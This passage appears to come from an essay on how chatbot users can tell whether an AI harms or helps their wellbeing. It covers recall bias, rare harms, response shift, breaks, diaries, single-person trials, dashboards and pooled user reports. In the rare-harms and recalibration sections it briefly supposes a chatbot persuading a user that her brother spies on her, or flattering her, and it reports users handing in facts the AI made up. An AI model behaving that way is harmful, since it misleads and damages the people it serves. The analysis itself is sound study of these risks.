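Most users simply ask themselves whether they feel better than they used to, rather than keeping scores. Anvari and Lakens (2021) studied how large a change in mood has to be before people report one. They had 775 Dutch students and British adults rate ten positive and ten negative feelings on five-point scales, then rate them again two or five days later. The second time, participants also said whether they felt more or less positive and negative than before.

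People who said they felt "a little more positive" had improved by 0.26 points more than people who said they felt the same. Those who felt "a little less positive" had declined by 0.39 points more. The corresponding figures for negative feelings were 0.33 and 0.21. In terms of how much people differ from each other, these changes are roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. Many of the effects in chatbot trials are smaller, including the 0.10 fall in loneliness after a break from AI. (The 0.3 to 0.5 range is an average rather than a threshold, and some people reported a change in the opposite direction from their scores.)

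Participants' reports of change correlated at 0.47 with the actual change in their positive mood, so they were informative. But the reports also correlated at 0.37 with how positive people felt at the time, and at practically zero with how positive they had felt before. Someone who compared the two moods accurately would give them equal weight. Anvari (2023), in *Validity of the Anchor in Estimating the Smallest Subjectively Experienced Difference*, found a similar pattern among 903 people after only one day. A user who wonders whether she is happier than before she had ChatGPT may have to remember how she felt a year ago, and her answer may mostly reflect her current mood.

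### Rare harms

Some harms are large enough to notice but too rare for most users to encounter. Suppose one conversation in a thousand does serious damage, for example by convincing a user that her brother is spying on her. A user who has one conversation a day would have a 74 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of going 300 days, or about ten months, without a damaging one. She would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering one.

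A user who has had 300 good conversations with a chatbot has some evidence that bad ones are rare. If one in a hundred went badly wrong, she would have had only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding them all, so the true rate is probably lower. But a chatbot with a lower rate can still be harmful on average. If one conversation in a thousand set her back 2,000 points and each of the others gained her one point, she would lose about one point per conversation on average. Yet after 300 conversations, 74 per cent of users would have experienced only gains.

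She also has to recognise the harm when it happens, which is hard if the harm is a false belief. If she noticed only half of the damaging conversations, her chance of noticing none in 300 would rise to 86 per cent.

Real risks also vary by topic, as Sharma and colleagues found when they compared conversations about relationships with conversations about software. A programmer who has had 300 good conversations about code has learned little about what might happen if she asks about her marriage. Risks can also vary by user. If a thousand users have 300 conversations each, and 300 of those 300,000 conversations are bad, the bad ones might all happen to ten vulnerable people, and the other 990 users would have nothing to report.

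### Slow harms and changing standards

A slow decline is hard to see from one week to the next. A 10-point fall in a user's mood over a year averages about 0.2 points a week, but with the daily variation that Moeck and colleagues found, two successive weekly averages would typically differ by about 6 points by chance alone. A diary would help because the user could compare the averages for the first and twelfth months, which would differ by about 9 points, with a standard error of about 3 if the days were independent. The user still couldn't tell from the diary whether the chatbot was responsible.

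A diary can also fail to show a decline if the user's standards change. Quality-of-life researchers call this response shift. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of a person who rated their chronic pain at 7 out of 10. They later rated the same pain at 5, because the worse pain of a kidney stone had changed their idea of severe pain.

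*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes three kinds of response shift. The kidney stone led to recalibration, a change in what the numbers mean to the person. In reprioritisation, some parts of life come to matter more or less. In reconceptualisation, the person's idea of what they are rating changes, as when "a good social life" comes to include conversations with a chatbot.

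Recalibration, a change in the standard a person uses to rate something, could hide a harm. Suppose a woman sees friends twice a week and rates her social life 7 out of 10. Two years later she sees them once a fortnight, but she has come to think of that as normal and still gives it a 7. Patients seem to do something similar. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of interview studies, found signs of recalibration in 10 of 14 studies, and many patients had lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. Recalibration can also make a harmless change look bad, for example if a flattering chatbot has raised a user's standards for her friends.

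If the woman now cares less about seeing friends, her rating of 7 may accurately describe how well her life suits her. Whether she has lost anything then depends on whether we judge by her present values or her earlier ones, and we can't settle that with more data. She can guard against recalibration, though, by recording how many evenings she spends with friends, since that count doesn't depend on what she means by a 7. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether chatbot users undergo response shift.

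### Taking a break

Users might judge a product better after a break from it, because they have some experience of life without it. In the best-known test, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*) randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent more time watching television alone and socialising with friends and family. They reported higher well-being and became less politically polarised, but knew less about the news.

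After the break, they also put a lower monetary value on Facebook and used it much less. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much such a product benefits people, because those measures rely on what users think it is worth before they have tried living without it.

Participants valued Facebook less after the break, which is consistent with the rise in their well-being, so the break may have brought their opinions closer to the truth. But they may have valued it less only because they had lost the habit of using it, which can happen with a helpful product too. The experiment also took place just before an election, when Facebook may have been less pleasant than usual.

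It is unclear whether a break from a chatbot has the same effect on opinion. Zhao and colleagues' main paper on the ChatGPT experiment does not report what participants thought of ChatGPT before and after the break. Two weeks after the break, people who had given up AI for 14 days reported using it less than people who had given it up for one day. However, among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, there was no detectable difference in use between the two groups. Some people may have believed they had cut down when they had not, although the records covered fewer people and only ChatGPT.

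The timing of the judgement may also matter. At that follow-up, people who had taken the longer break felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Neither difference was detectable on the last day of the break. If these effects are real, someone who judged the break on its last day would have missed them.

### Diaries and single-person trials

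Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, asked teenagers to report their mood six times a day for a week, a common method called experience sampling. After passively using social media, 46 per cent of the teenagers tended to feel better, 44 per cent no different and 10 per cent worse.

A week is too short to judge reliably how social media affects an individual user. Each teenager could supply at most 42 reports. By the formula above, comparing 21 reports after social media use with 21 others would reliably detect only an effect of about 0.86 or more, so the study probably put some teenagers in the wrong category. The teenagers also chose when to use social media, and boredom might affect both that choice and their mood. *Adolescents’ Self-Regulation of Social Media Use* followed 19 teenagers for about 30 days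 each, and its researchers warn that even this may have been too few days to detect smaller effects.

Experience sampling with chatbots has mainly been a research tool. In *Beyond Her* (2026), people reported their mood repeatedly during a week of talking to role-play companions, then answered questions about depression a week later. The study used these reports to examine the companions' effects, but did not test whether people who saw their own records became better at judging a companion.

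A single-person trial like the one with statins would add random assignment to the diary. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024) explains that with one participant, researchers can gain statistical power only by adding periods or taking more measurements in each. Extra measurements on the same day help less than extra days, because one bad event can lower all of that day's mood scores.

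*Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (Tang and Landes, 2019) cites two reviews of medical trials of this kind, in which the median patient completed only three pairs of treatments. The paper's own method, which allows for correlation over time, needs at least four. Even with 12 pairs, an effect must be at least 0.77 standard deviations of the paired differences for the method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. This threshold rises to 1.25 if successive differences have a correlation of 0.4.

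Johansson would also know which days were ChatGPT days, and Totterdell and colleagues found that people's moods were more likely to improve when they expected them to. *Sample size calculations for n-of-1 trials* (2021) discusses handling carryover effects with "washout" periods, which give a treatment's effects time to fade before the next comparison but leave time for fewer switches. No published single-person trial seems to have tested a chatbot.

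### Dashboards and other people

According to *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, many teenagers could not accurately report which platforms they had used in the past two weeks, and on average they substantially overestimated their daily time on each. A dashboard could show a chatbot user how many hours she actually spent, but she would still have to work out whether they harmed her.

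*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see their dependence on AI, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how this changes over time, may be better signs of dependence than session length. Sharma and colleagues likewise instructed their classifier not to treat a conversation as a sign of dependence just because it ran to a hundred messages. A dashboard showing a user that she now consults ChatGPT before every small decision might be more informative than one showing that she uses it for 40 minutes a day.

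Young adults have proposed dashboards of this kind. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), they designed weekly recaps of time and topics, a "mood weather" chart, timers, and a "ChatGPT Wrapped" summary to share with friends. Nobody in that study tested whether these designs improve anyone's judgement.

*GROW* (2026) describes a working well-being chatbot with a dashboard. Students said that seeing their goals, values and progress on the dashboard helped them notice patterns and reconsider their priorities. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not compare what students noticed with any measured effect, and people can find patterns even in a chart of random moods.

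*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists some simpler aids designed for other technologies. One is a Facebook extension that asks users why they have opened the site and keeps reminding them of their answer. A chatbot could do the same. A user who types "decide whether to apologise to my sister" before she starts can later check whether she decided or spent an hour going over the quarrel. But like a warning label, such a prompt might change what users think of a chatbot more than how it affects them.

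A friend who remembers what the user was like a year ago can help too. Anvari and Lakens note that researchers can ask a therapist or someone close to a person to rate how that person has changed. But friends see behaviour better than feelings, and some disapprove of chatbots on principle, so "Do I call you less than I used to?" is a better question to ask them than "Is ChatGPT bad for me?" Researchers do not seem to have tested whether friends judge a chatbot's effects more accurately than users do.

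### What the rule can catch

The rule of thumb works well for effects that are large, quick and repeated. Suppose that after a nightmare Johansson gets back to sleep in 15 minutes if she talks to ChatGPT and an hour if she doesn't, with a standard deviation of 25 minutes. The effect is 1.8 standard deviations, and she could detect it in about five bad nights with ChatGPT and five without. She has probably had enough of both to judge correctly that ChatGPT helps her sleep, even without a coin or a diary.

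The researcher's standard of proof is also stricter than Johansson needs. A scientist who announces a false effect may mislead thousands of people, but Johansson only has to choose between keeping ChatGPT and dropping it. If she tossed her coin each morning and went with whichever kind of day had the higher average mood, she would need about 35 days of each kind, rather than 392, for an 80 per cent chance of choosing correctly when the effect is 0.2. A wrong choice would lower her average mood by only about 2 points out of 100. An effect that small could still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, or to its regulators.

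Users can also pool their experience. If a hundred people each tossed a coin every day for about a month to decide whether to use a chatbot, they would have roughly 1,600 days with it and 1,600 without, enough to detect an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Pooling is even more useful for rare harms. If a harm occurred in one in a thousand conversations, a thousand users with 300 conversations each would expect about 300 incidents, although most of them might see none.

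Users pool their experience by posting online. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) found people who described giving up AI after recognising that it had damaged their mental health, and others who had been embarrassed after handing in work with facts the AI had made up. A user who reads such posts can learn what a serious harm looks like before she experiences it, but not how likely it is. People who have become slightly lonelier without noticing also won't post about it.
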